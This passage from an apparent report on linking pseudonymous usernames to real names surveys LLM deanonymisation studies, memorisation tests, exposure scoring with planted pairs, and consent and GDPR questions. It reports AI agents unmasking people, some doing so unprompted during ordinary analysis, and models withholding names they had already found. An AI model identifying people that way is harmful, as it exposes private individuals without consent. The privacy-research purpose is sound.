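All the Hacker News users in these tests had publicly linked their account to their real name, so even with the name removed, their posts probably reveal more about them than the posts of people who want to hide. The split Reddit accounts were also artificial, because both halves came from the same account, while a secret second account might differ from the main one in tone and subject.

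Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high for these reasons, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real accounts. Even if it does, lower recall would reduce precision. Suppose the agent still named the wrong person for 25 of 338 accounts but, because the owners were more careful, correctly identified only 45 instead of 226. Its precision would be 45 out of 70, or 64%.

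They also estimated that the method would still find 9% of owners at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match in the pool. The evidence for this estimate is weak because that precision allows the method to wrongly name an owner for only about one unmatched account in a million, and the test contained only 5,000 unmatched accounts. The estimate must therefore come from a confidence threshold at which none of the 5,000 produced a false match. That result is also consistent with a false-match rate as high as 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%.

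On a site with a million accounts, 100 of which have a match, the method would then correctly identify nine owners and could attach wrong names to about 600 other accounts, which would be a precision of 1.5%. The true precision could be anywhere between that and the reported 90% or better, and only a much larger test could determine it.

#### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic released transcripts of 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some details redacted. The interviewees had not publicly linked themselves to the transcripts. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, studied the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. A model with web search matched six of these to specific publications, taking about four minutes and costing less than 50 cents per interview. Some of the publications were theses, which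 have a single author. The others narrowed the interviewee down to one of a paper's co-authors.

The model had marked seven matches as very likely. Li checked all of them by hand and rejected one, in which the interviewee's main project still seemed to be under review. When Li reported the findings, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

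Lermen and colleagues tried 33 of the scientists' interviews and judged that they had identified nine, with two wrong names. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. That share is much lower than in the Hacker News test, partly because many interviewees described ordinary jobs that leave little trace online. Neither team could check its matches against a list of participants, so even the verified ones remain uncertain.

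Wen and Li built a test with known answers. They wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, then tested whether 15 combinations of models and settings could identify those people. The best five named the right person in 47 to 48% of cases. Two of them used models that anyone can download, so a company's refusal rules may not stop a determined user. Some models identified people without searching, using only what they had learned in training.

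When Wen and Li kept only the answers that the six strongest search-enabled combinations marked as highly confident, precision rose from 18–45% to 89–97%. But when a search had found the right person and the model failed to identify them, it named another real person 82% of the time.

They also tested defences on 143 of the interviews in which at least one model had previously identified the person. After software masked names and similar details, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing identifying facts with false ones cut average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%, but it also made the text untrue. Instructing the models to protect privacy cut average accuracy to 21.6%, but in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name during its search.

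#### Ratings and searches

The same approach works on records with very little text. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the older Netflix experiment with AI agents. They gave an agent two film ratings from one person, with the scores and dates slightly altered, and asked it to find that person among 1,000 Netflix users. GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time, compared with 56.0 to 60.2% for the older method. With eight ratings, both models and the older method exceeded 97%.

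A second experiment used search histories that AOL released in 2006. Ko and colleagues chose 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests and removed any that contained an explicit name. An agent with web access found ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm. The histories were not a random sample, so the rate of ten out of 40 doesn't apply to AOL users in general.

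A model can also identify people without being asked to. In artificial cases that each contained one hidden link, Claude 4.5 connected a record to the right person in 16 of 20 cases while doing an ordinary analysis task. An agent used to clean or describe a corpus could therefore create new links between usernames and real names, so the team using it should check the agent's notes and intermediate files as well as its final output.

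### Counting the wrong names

A team can estimate the risk in its own corpus with a similar test. It can pick accounts whose owners openly state their names, hide those names and see how many a capable agent recovers. The test should also include accounts whose owners are missing from the candidate pool, to measure how often the agent names someone when it should abstain. The results form a new identity table, so the team needs to store them securely and delete them afterwards. Lermen and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics board and released neither their code nor their data.

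If someone used a matching method like those above to rebuild a table the size of UniMaia's, with 5,793 rows, about 579 rows would contain the wrong name at 90% precision. At 99% precision, about 58 would.

These errors would be hard to spot because a matching method tends to choose someone who resembles the username's true owner. A wrong match for an American grandmaster would probably be another American grandmaster with a similar rating, so a reader who checked the row against public facts might find no discrepancy.

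Checking a sample helps only if the checker has independent evidence, such as the owner's own statement. If a team checks 300 random rows this way and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, or about 56 wrong names in the whole table. To lower that limit to six names, it would have to check about 2,000 rows, more than a third of the table, and find no errors.

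## Testing what a trained model learns and repeats

A model can reproduce a training passage that contains Ines's name and still fail to answer the question "Who plays as copperheron?" Suppose its training data included the club newsletter that congratulates her and mentions her username. Given the first half of the newsletter, the model may continue it word for word, including her name, which is verbatim memorisation. Answering the question requires what researchers call association, a link between username and name that still works when the wording changes.

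A model with web access can look up the real name behind a username while answering, so anyone testing for memorised names has to switch search off. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026), for example, describes an agent that finds its candidate authors through web search by default, so a correct answer from it is weak evidence of what its model learned in training. Switching off search may not be enough. In an early run for *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) noticed that the coding assistant Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written. They ran most of their tests through a plain programming interface instead, which gives the model no account details.

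Early extraction experiments tested whether models would repeat training text word for word. In 2021, researchers generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and found hundreds of passages copied from its training data, including one person's contact details. In 2023, another group made ChatGPT output training text, some of it personal, by asking it to repeat a single word forever. These studies showed that models can retain personal details, but the researchers didn't control how often each passage appeared in the training data, so they couldn't measure how many repetitions lead to memorisation.

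### How many repeats it takes

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained their own models so they could control how often particular passages appeared in the training data. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and learned from 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text. For each model, the researchers trained a second one on the same corpus with planted passages added. They randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and deleted 7,540 documents that already matched planted text. The planted copies made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

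Some of the planted passages were biographies of invented people, with details such as birthplace, university, occupation, email address and a long identification code. When the prompt contained the biography up to the missing detail, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied that detail nearly 100% of the time after 16 repeats. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the person's name.

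The email address is the closest thing in these biographies to a username, because it is a fairly arbitrary string attached to a name. When the biographies were highly repeated, the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens picked the right address from 15 similar ones 86% of the time. The models could complete the identification code when given the rest of the biography, but they wrote a generic sentence when given only the name. A model can therefore reproduce one fact from a passage and not another, so a test on email addresses can't replace a test on usernames.

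Another set of planted passages, unlike the biographies, contains usernames. Wei and colleagues took conversations between paid online workers who had each played a character based on a short description, such as someone who loves dancing and hates country music. They gave one speaker in each conversation an invented username and left that speaker's description out of the corpus. They then tested whether the models could connect the username to the description using only what the speaker had said.

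When choosing among ten descriptions for a username, the models did little better than the 10% expected from guessing. When choosing among ten usernames for a description, the larger model trained on the smaller corpus did best, scoring 34% with chats repeated 64 times. A model can form a weak link between a username and facts its owner only implied. But no speaker in these chats had a real name, so Hubble did not test whether models link usernames to real names.

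The other findings about repetition should still apply to such pairs:

- The 8-billion-parameter model memorised passages after fewer repeats than the 1-billion-parameter model.
- With the same number of repeats, models memorised less when the corpus was five times larger.
- Text planted only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while text planted only in the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread throughout.

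The last two findings are a concern for a team that adapts an existing model to a specialist corpus. The corpus is small and comes at the end of training, so an identity table in it probably leaves a stronger trace in the model than it would in a large web collection.

Varied wording also helps a model learn an association. Wei and colleagues trained another set of models on biographies that a language model had reworded in several ways. At high repeat counts, the larger model answered name-only questions better after training on these paraphrases than on exact copies. Teams that rely on deduplication, the automatic removal of repeated text, will catch the same newsletter on fifty websites but may miss fifty differently worded sentences that each link copperheron to Ines.

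Wei and colleagues tested whether a model predicted biographies planted in its training data better than similar ones that were not in the data, and found little trace of those that occurred only once. A score of 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation. For the largest model trained on the larger corpus, a simple version of the test scored 0.54 for biographies that occurred once, 0.90 for those that occurred 16 times and 1.0 for those that occurred 64 times. They describe their tests as lower bounds because a better question might reveal more.

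### Why the order of the words matters

Someone trying to identify copperheron from their posts has the username and wants the name. A sentence such as "Ines plays online as copperheron" puts the name first, and that order matters a great deal.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, each written in 30 different ways. When the training sentences put the description before the name, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked who fitted the description. When the sentences put the name first, the model never gave the right name, and it assigned that name no higher probability than a random one. Including other celebrities' facts in both orders in the training data didn't help.

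An identity table with usernames in its first column puts each username before the real name, which is the order a model needs to learn for someone to look up a name from a username. A newsletter that introduces Ines and then mentions her username has the reverse order. If the reversal curse held without exception, a team could almost ignore the newsletter.

The reversal curse still seems to hold for ordinary training when the corpus states a fact in only one order. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested it on four sets of invented facts. Most facts in each set occurred in both orders, so the models could learn that the relation was reversible, but the test facts occurred in only one. Models that learned by predicting the next token scored close to 0% on the reversed questions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models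 via Identity Bridge* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for a simplified model, in which the weights that would store the other order are still zero after training on one order.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also tried hiding parts of each sentence and training the model to fill them in. This raised the score on reversed questions to 45% for fictional celebrities and about 17% for comparisons between nonsense words. The gain disappeared when they never hid the item that the reversed question asks for, so a model apparently has to practise producing a name before it can supply it. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were no more similar than those of unrelated facts, as though the two were stored separately. Anyone trying to make a model unlearn the link between Ines and copperheron would therefore have to test the link in both directions.

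Reversal failures largely disappear when the training data links the username to the real name in both orders. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports nearly identical accuracy in the two directions in that case. A large web corpus may well contain both orders for someone with a long online history.

That may be why the effect is much milder for well-known facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of questions in the original order and 74% of reversed ones about facts it had stored. Letting it reason before answering cut the gap from nine percentage points to two. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder for any model.

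Calderon and colleagues conclude that models often store the reversed fact but can't retrieve it. Coda-Forno and colleagues found no sign that a model learns the reversed fact when it is trained on only one order. The two results are compatible if Wikipedia facts usually appear in training data in both orders. The multiple-choice result may also have a simpler explanation. When the right name is among the options, a model can check it in the order it learned, by recalling which username goes with "Ines".

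The reversal curse is therefore weak protection for an account with few possible owners. A model that can't answer "Who is copperheron?" may still pick the right name from a list of 16 grandmasters. A team that tests only with open questions would miss this.

A model that answers without reasoning first can also fail to recall rare facts it has stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages in the study, but without reasoning it could recall only 63.3% of those. For the most-visited pages, it had stored 99.5% and could recall 84.6% of those. Reasoning improved recall of the rare facts by about 20 points. These percentages don't transfer to Ines, because a pharmacist's chess account is probably less well documented than even the least-visited Wikipedia page. But one wrong answer doesn't prove that the model hasn't stored the link.

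### Naming the author of an unsigned text

Models can also learn a person's writing style and use it to connect a new text to the name or username attached to that person's older texts, even when the corpus doesn't contain an explicit link.

Desai and colleagues tested this in late 2026 by giving models a single text and asking who wrote it, without web access, a list of candidates or writing samples. To rule out memorised answers, they used texts that had never been public or that appeared after the main models' training. One set was 15,136 reviews of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a machine-learning conference that had never published the reviews or the names of the people who wrote them. One of the researchers, who had chaired the conference's programme, ran this part of the study himself with an ethics board's approval, so that nobody else on the team saw the reviews.

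Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 for 48.8%, Gemini 4 Argon for 37.7%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5.4%. DeepSeek's model was the only one of the five that anyone could download.

A second set contained 1,258 recent Reddit comments by 860 users. Here the task was to give the username, and Fable 5.2 did so for 31% of the comments. Its success depended heavily on how much the user had written in that part of Reddit over the previous year:

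| Posts and comments in the previous 12 months | Username correct |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 1 to 50 | 13% |
| More than 500 | 69% |

Results also varied by forum subject. Fable 5.2 identified 79% of the comments in a forum about the programming language C++ but only 13% in one about anthropology.

Neither experiment covers the whole path from a pseudonymous text to a legal name. The reviewers are researchers who publish under their own names, so the models' training data probably included plenty of signed text by many of them. The Reddit test ends at a username. But if Ines leaves an unsigned comment on another site, a model trained on copperheron's posts could attribute the comment to copperheron, and an identity table in the same corpus could link that username to her legal name. Nobody has measured how often both steps succeed.

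Older models were much worse at this kind of task. In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) tried to identify people in 7,673 Swiss court rulings from which the court had removed the names. Only two of the models identified anyone, and each identified a single person. The best models often identified the subjects of Wikipedia biographies whose names had been masked. The training data presumably contained far less about the people in the rulings, so the models had little to recall.

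#### How a model uses the text

Models identify some writers by the content of their text rather than its style. In a set of published peer reviews from other fields, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't. Desai and colleagues also tested Opus 5.5 on 34 new papers, and it named a co-author for 12% of them from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. A chess player who discusses the same unusual opening on every site could be identified in the same way.

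Adding the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers also raised Fable 5.2's accuracy on a sample of 2,000 ICML reviews from 55% to 76%. The highest possible accuracy was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that an older downloadable model, Qwen2.5-72B, similarly narrowed the candidates for each anonymous paper to about two on average. The true author was among them 61.6% of the time, nearly three times the rate for human judges.

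Desai and colleagues found that rewriting a text with another model was only a partial defence. It reduced Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit comments from 16.8% to 10.4%, and two models' accuracy on a small set of private reviews from about 41% to 15%.

#### What this means for a test

Fable 5.2 reported at least 25% confidence in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. Only 0.3% of its answers were both wrong and at least 80% confident. A searcher can therefore discard most of the wrong guesses by ignoring low-confidence answers. Reporting only average accuracy understates the danger to the people a model identifies most reliably.

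Accuracy also depends on how much a model reasons. Desai and colleagues had each model rate its familiarity with each Reddit account from 0 to 3, given only the username. For accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as slightly familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. For very familiar accounts, it stayed near 90% at every setting. This matches what Calderon and colleagues found with rare facts.

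The familiarity rating is an easy first check for a team that can't inspect a model's training data. Opus 5.5's ratings were a better predictor of which accounts it would identify than the accounts' posting activity was. But a model may rate a username as highly familiar and still be unable to connect it to a legal name.

Refusals can hide what a model has learned. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used Claude Code, but for only 14 when they used the API. A team that tests through a single product may be measuring that product's restrictions.

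### Testing with invented pairs

A dataset builder can use Hubble's design to find out how often a username and a real name must occur together before a model learns the link. The builder invents pairs of usernames and names, adds them to a copy of the corpus, trains a model on it and tries to extract the pairs from the model. This puts nobody's privacy at risk if the builder checks that the invented usernames and names don't belong to real players.

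Hubble's proportions are a sensible starting point. It used more passages at low repeat counts, where the effect is small and hard to measure, and fewer at high counts. In the same proportions, a builder who plants 50 pairs 256 times each would plant 100 pairs 64 times each, 250 pairs 16 times each, 500 pairs four times each, and another 500 pairs once each. A further 1,400 pairs would be left out of the corpus. The test needs 2,800 pairs and 25,700 planted sentences, a tiny fraction of most corpora.

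The planted sentences should resemble the ones that carry real pairs, whether those are table rows, newsletter items or filled templates. The builder should also randomly choose which pairs always appear with the username first, which always appear with the name first and which appear in both orders. Otherwise the test can't separate the effect of repetition from the reversal curse.

After training, the builder prompts the model for the name given the username, and for the username given the name. Open-ended questions show what answer an ordinary user would get. But they miss a name that the model ranks second or third, so the builder also needs a score that measures partial knowledge.

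#### Measuring exposure

The usual score is exposure. The builder draws up a long list of decoys, which are invented names of the same kind as the true one. The model assigns a probability to each name as the answer to "Who plays as copperheron?", and the builder sorts the names from most to least likely. Then

exposure = log₂(number of decoys) − log₂(rank of the true name).

With 1,048,576 (2²⁰) decoys and the true name ranked fourth, the exposure is 20 − 2 = 18 bits. Each bit halves the candidate pool, as with the clues in the previous section, so the model's ranking has reduced a pool of about a million names to four.

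If the model has learned nothing about a pair, the true name is equally likely to land anywhere in the list. The chance of reaching a given exposure by luck is therefore easy to calculate:

| Rank of the true name | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 bits | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 4 | 18 bits | 1 in 262,144 |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 |
| 524,288 | 1 bit | 1 in 2 |

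Pairs that a model has not learned score about 1.4 bits on average. Among the 1,400 pairs that never entered the corpus, one or two should reach 10 bits by chance, so a single planted pair at 10 bits is weak evidence that the model learned it. A single pair at 18 bits is strong evidence.

This calculation assumes that the true names look just like the decoys. If the true names are common and the decoys are unusual, the model will score the true names higher even if it has learned nothing about the usernames. The never-planted pairs reveal this problem because their scores will also be too high.

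The builder should score the never-planted pairs with the same model that trained on the planted ones. In Hubble, models trained on planted biographies also assigned higher probability to unseen biographies in the same format, because they had learned the format. Comparing the planted pairs' scores with those from an older model would count some of that increase as memorisation.

Suppose pairs that occurred up to four times average 1.4 bits, the same as the never-planted pairs, while pairs that occurred 16 times with the username first average nine bits. The builder can then count how often each real pair occurs in the corpus and treat anyone whose pair occurs more than four times as exposed. If the pairs that always put the name first still average 1.4 bits after 16 repeats, the builder should also score them from name to username, with other usernames as decoys, before calling them safe.

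The test can't prove that a link is absent, since another wording might reveal it. A high score also doesn't mean that the model will produce the name unprompted. The Hubble models could pick a person's identification code from a list but didn't produce it when given only the name. Reporting exposure alongside the share of open questions answered correctly shows both whether the model favors the correct name over alternatives and how often it produces that name.

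A pilot run with a small model and a small corpus can understate the risk, because a small model needs more repeats to memorise a pair, or overstate it, because each repeat counts for more in a small corpus. These errors may not cancel out, so the final model needs its own test, which can also show whether a safeguard such as differential privacy worked as intended. The builder should remove the planted pairs before releasing the corpus, because later users could mistake the invented owners for real ones.

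### Counting the prompts in UniMaia

UniMaia, a chess model that follows written prompts, shows why a team has to check a model's outputs as well as its inputs. If the switches that include or omit each detail are balanced, a quarter of the 2,048 templates in its larger set have slots for both a username and a real name. Half of the training examples use this set, so about one prompt in eight would have both slots, or some 8 million of the 67 million training positions. The smaller set of 160 templates would add more.

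The program can fill both slots only when a player in the game is among the 5,793 entries in the identity table, and Siu and Istead don't report how often that happened. If it happened in 1% of the more than 8 million prompts, about 84,000 prompts would link a username to a real name, or 14 to 15 per entry on average. Active players would appear far more often. In Hubble, the larger model could complete a biography almost perfectly after 16 repeats. The UniMaia prompts also vary in wording, which should help a model learn the association.

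UniMaia can't print a name because it outputs only a probability for each legal chess move. It is trained only to predict the move that a human played. The name and username are part of the input, so the model is never trained to produce them. In experiments by Coda-Forno and colleagues, models that never had to predict an item couldn't supply it later.

Someone could still compare the moves that UniMaia predicts for a username with those it predicts for a real name, to see whether the model treats them as the same player. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the signal would probably be weak. In CHSM8, the similar project that put famous players' names into prompts, using the right player's name improved move prediction by less than two percentage points over using another top player's name.

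The base version of ChessGPT, which UniMaia uses to read its prompts, is a better model to test because it learned to predict text, including player names. A reviewer can test it separately with open questions and exposure scores, and any link found this way between a username and a real name would come from ChessGPT's own corpus.

The published identity table is a more immediate risk than the model, because looking up a username in it doesn't depend on repetition or a favourable word order. Another team could also use the table and templates to train a text-generating model, which would be trained to predict each word of the filled prompts, including the names.

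## Deciding whether the link may be used: consent, public data and law

A team that finds usernames linked to real names has to decide which links, if any, it may keep. It can rarely make one decision for a whole table, because the same table may list both a grandmaster who streams under her own name and a pharmacist whose colleagues don't know about her account. For each group of people, the team should ask what the site promised them, who made the link public, whether they are children, and why the team needs their names. The answers also provide most of the facts needed for the legal test under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

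### What did the site promise?

Players who want Lichess to display their chess title must send it a photo of an identity document and a selfie holding it, according to Lichess' *Frequently Asked Questions*. The rules in Lichess' *Title Verification* then allow them to stay anonymous to other users. An account with "GM" beside an unfamiliar username therefore belongs to someone who proved their name to Lichess on the understanding that Lichess would not share it.

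Lichess has withheld players' real names even when it was awkward, as when anonymous grandmasters took the top three places in a tournament for titled players. In its announcement of the result, *You Don't Get to Know Who Won the Titled Arena, Sorry*, Lichess wrote that revealing a user's identity without consent is highly unethical and a serious crime in Europe. The claim about crime goes too far. The usual penalty under the GDPR is a fine from a regulator, though some countries also treat certain breaches as crimes.

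After another tournament, Lichess argued that everyone on the internet has a right to be anonymous and that websites must protect their users' identities as far as they can. It also said that some very strong players might stop taking part if they had to give their names. Lichess added that it might one day require names in these tournaments, as other sites do. Such a change would apply only to players who entered afterwards, so it would not permit anyone to name those who played under the old rule.

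Chess.com lets a titled player have two accounts (*What are the rules for titled player accounts?*). The public account must show the player's full legal name, and only that account can enter official events and events with prize money. The other account is anonymous and meant for private training, and a player who reveals her name on it risks forfeiture. A program that collects every account attributed to a player's name will mix the public account, which anyone may link to her, with the anonymous one, which nobody should. A team therefore has to record permission for each account, not just for each player.

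A leaked link is hard to undo. Lichess doesn't let users change their usernames, because each one is stored in "databases, exports, logs, and people's minds". An exposed player can either keep the account or abandon it and lose its rating and history.

Someone who compiles an identity table made none of these promises. But players relied on them, and the compiler removes that protection without asking the players.

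### Who made the link public?

If Ines types her name into her own profile, she has chosen to show it to people who visit that account, and she can delete it later. If her club's newsletter mentions her username, somebody else chose to publish the link, perhaps with her knowledge. If a forum user guesses who she is, she has no say, and the guess may be wrong. When Lichess announced the unnamed winners, it jokingly invited readers to make such guesses confidently, based on rumours.

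UniMaia's identity table has no notes on the source of each pairing, so a team that inherits it can't tell which names came from profiles and which from rumours. The team can visit each account and keep only the rows where the owner's profile states the name, since those are the ones it may be able to use. The new table would probably have far fewer than 5,793 rows, but each row would have a source and a date.

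#### The OkCupid release

People who publish linked data often argue that every fact in it was already public. In May 2016, Danish students released data that a program had copied from the profiles of nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid. The files included usernames, ages, locations, sexual orientation and answers to many personal questions. When somebody asked on Twitter whether the group had anonymised the data, one of the students replied that it was already public.

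Critics pointed out that the program had used an OkCupid account to collect the profiles, and that some users had chosen to show their profiles only to other members. The dataset had no column for real names, but anyone who had used the same username elsewhere was easy to trace. The site hosting the files removed them after OkCupid made a copyright complaint, which was a remedy available to the company but not to the people in the data.

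The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what the "already public" argument leaves out. On her view, a new use of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A doctor may pass a patient's diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. To compare two uses, Nissenbaum looks at who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

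Both uses below concern Ines, but everything else changes.

| | A game on the chess site | A row in an identity table |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ines | A compiler she has never met |
| Recipients | Opponents and spectators | Anyone who downloads the file, including her employer |
| Information | Moves, username, rating | The same, plus her legal name |
| Terms | She can stop playing or close the account | Copies stay in circulation whatever she does |

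A weakness of the theory is that people disagree about a setting's norms, and customs can be bad. Nissenbaum therefore accepts a new use that breaks a norm if it serves the setting's purposes better than the old practice did. Publicly marking cheats' accounts on a chess site might pass that test, because fair competition is one of the site's purposes. Naming thousands of players so that a model predicts moves slightly better seems much harder to justify.

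#### What users expect

Surveys give a rough idea of which uses people expect. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, commissioned by the privacy group noyb, only 7% wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI training. noyb was campaigning against that training at the time, and fewer people will say they want a use than would say they accept it.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,101 US adults in 2023 about companies' use of AI to collect and analyse personal information. Among those who had heard of AI, 81% expected companies to use the information in ways people would not be comfortable with. This result measures distrust of companies more than objections to any particular use.

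Fiesler and Proferes (2018) surveyed 268 Twitter users for *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics*. Few knew that researchers could use their public tweets, and most thought researchers should need consent. Their answers also depended on who was doing the research, what it was about and how the results would appear. The sample was small and did not represent Twitter users as a whole.

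None of these surveys asked how people would feel about having their legal name linked to their pseudonymous account. People who object to a company training on their posts would presumably object more to the link, but this is a guess.

#### Why CC0 is not consent

The game archive and the identity table used for UniMaia both carry the CC0 label, which waives copyright, but the label gives less assurance for the table. *Mixture of Masters* reports that Lichess itself releases the game archive under CC0. Lichess is a known publisher that can give up its own rights, and its players know that others can see their games under their usernames. The table that Siu and Istead used has no known author.

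Knowing who made the table wouldn't solve the consent problem. Copyright belongs to whoever made a work, and Ines did not make the table. A photographer can give up the copyright in a picture of a patient without the patient's consent. Under the legal text of CC0, the person who applies it disclaims responsibility for obtaining any consents that a use of the work requires, which leaves that to whoever uses the table.

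A CC0 label on a table linking usernames to real names may waive very little copyright. A single fact, such as who owns an account, has no copyright, although the selection or arrangement of many facts sometimes does. The label does not affect the privacy interests of the players in the table.

### Is the person a child?

An identity table of strong chess players probably includes some children. The GDPR gives children's interests extra weight when a company uses personal data without consent. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*, reports that draft guidance from European regulators lists skipping websites aimed at minors as a way to collect less data. That advice doesn't help much with a chess site, where children and adults play one another.

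A team that holds only usernames usually can't tell which players are children. If it has real names, it can look up birth years, which FIDE publishes, but by then it has already identified the children. It should therefore check birth years as soon as it receives an identity table and delete the children's rows before anyone uses the rest.

Checking players' current ages would miss those who chose their usernames as children and have since grown up. UniMaia's training games run from 2013 to 2022, so a player who was 20 at the end of that period was about 11 at the start. Removing everyone who was under 18 during any of their games would protect these players.

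### Why does the team need the name?

Some reasons for linking a username to a name are good, but they usually justify a narrower link than a general identity table provides.

Professional chess players who compete under their own names face the least risk from having their usernames linked to their real names. Many stream their games and want people to find them, and Chess.com requires a legal name on the account they use for prize events. A team that takes the name from such an account respects the terms on which the player published it, but that permission doesn't extend to the same player's practice account.

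Exposing cheats is a stronger reason, since honest players lose money and titles to them. Chess.com used to close most titled players' accounts privately. In *Fair Play Titled Player Closure Process*, Korley announced that Chess.com would publicly mark a titled player's account as closed if the player cheated in a prize event, or in casual play on a "second chance" account. Chess.com bases each decision on game data and an investigation, and it can mark one account without publishing a list of everyone else's. A journalist who exposes one cheat can also weigh the evidence and ask for a reply. A table of several thousand notable players includes neither check, and an error in it could link an innocent person to a cheat's account.

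Historians also have an interest in knowing who played which games. The archive PGNMentor holds more than a million games, mainly by notable players and from in-person tournaments, and collects them partly for their historical value. Those players competed in public under their own names. Online games by anonymous grandmasters may matter just as much to future historians, and it would be a pity if nobody could ever learn who played them. But Lichess already holds the verified identities, so a player could agree to let it release her name after she retires or dies, and a training corpus does not need to preserve the link in the meantime.

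The most technical argument for linking accounts to names is that a model will score too high if it is tested on games it trained on, and a player with two accounts can cause this without anyone noticing. Researchers can often avoid the problem without names. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* describes randomly assigning 10% of accounts to exploration, 80% to evaluation and 10% to a held-back group, and setting aside all games from December 2020 to test predictions of future play. Siu and Istead similarly trained on games up to 2022 and tested on games from 2023.

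Neither method detects a second account, so a study of named players may need a list of their accounts, as Hanna's study of eight elite players did. A team can store the list separately from the corpus, give only one program access to it, and delete it after the tests.

### European law

The GDPR covers organisations in the EU and some outside it, including those that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. Siu and Istead work at Canadian universities, so it is uncertain whether the law covered their use of the identity table. The law would clearly cover a Berlin company that downloaded the same file.

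Hobbyists are not automatically exempt from the GDPR. It exempts purely personal or household activities, but in 2003 the EU's Court of Justice held that the same exemption in an earlier law did not protect a Swedish church volunteer who had described her colleagues on a web page, because anyone could read the page. The same reasoning would apply to a chess fan who posts a table linking usernames to real names on an open forum.

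#### When a username is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the data's holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology available. Whether the same data counts as personal can therefore change over time. In a Hacker News experiment by Lermen and colleagues, an AI agent could attempt to identify a user for between one and four dollars, which makes it harder to argue that nobody is reasonably likely to try.

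The GDPR's definition of pseudonymisation is stricter than the everyday one. It means processing personal data so that nobody can attribute it to a specific person without additional information, which the organisation must keep separately and protect. An identity table is such information, so replacing usernames in a corpus with codes doesn't count as pseudonymisation if the table that reverses the codes is in the same public folder.

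The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection regulators, adopted draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025 (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025, *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation*). Under the guidelines, an organisation should define a "pseudonymisation domain", the group of people whom the method should prevent from identifying anyone. For a dataset that anybody can download, that group is effectively everyone. The EDPB was still working on the guidelines in February 2026, when it published a summary of comments from 115 participants at an event on the subject (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*).

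The most important recent ruling arose from the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them it would share data with Deloitte.

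In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on three points, as it explained in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025):

- A personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, so a regulator need not analyse its content, purpose or effects to establish the connection.
- Pseudonymised data is not personal data in all cases and for everyone. If the method effectively prevents a recipient from identifying people, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
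- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the organisation that collects it can identify them at that time. It makes no difference whether the later recipient can.

The Court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. The ruling applied the data-protection law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts points out in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* that this law and the GDPR define personal data and pseudonymisation identically, so the ruling also guides private companies.

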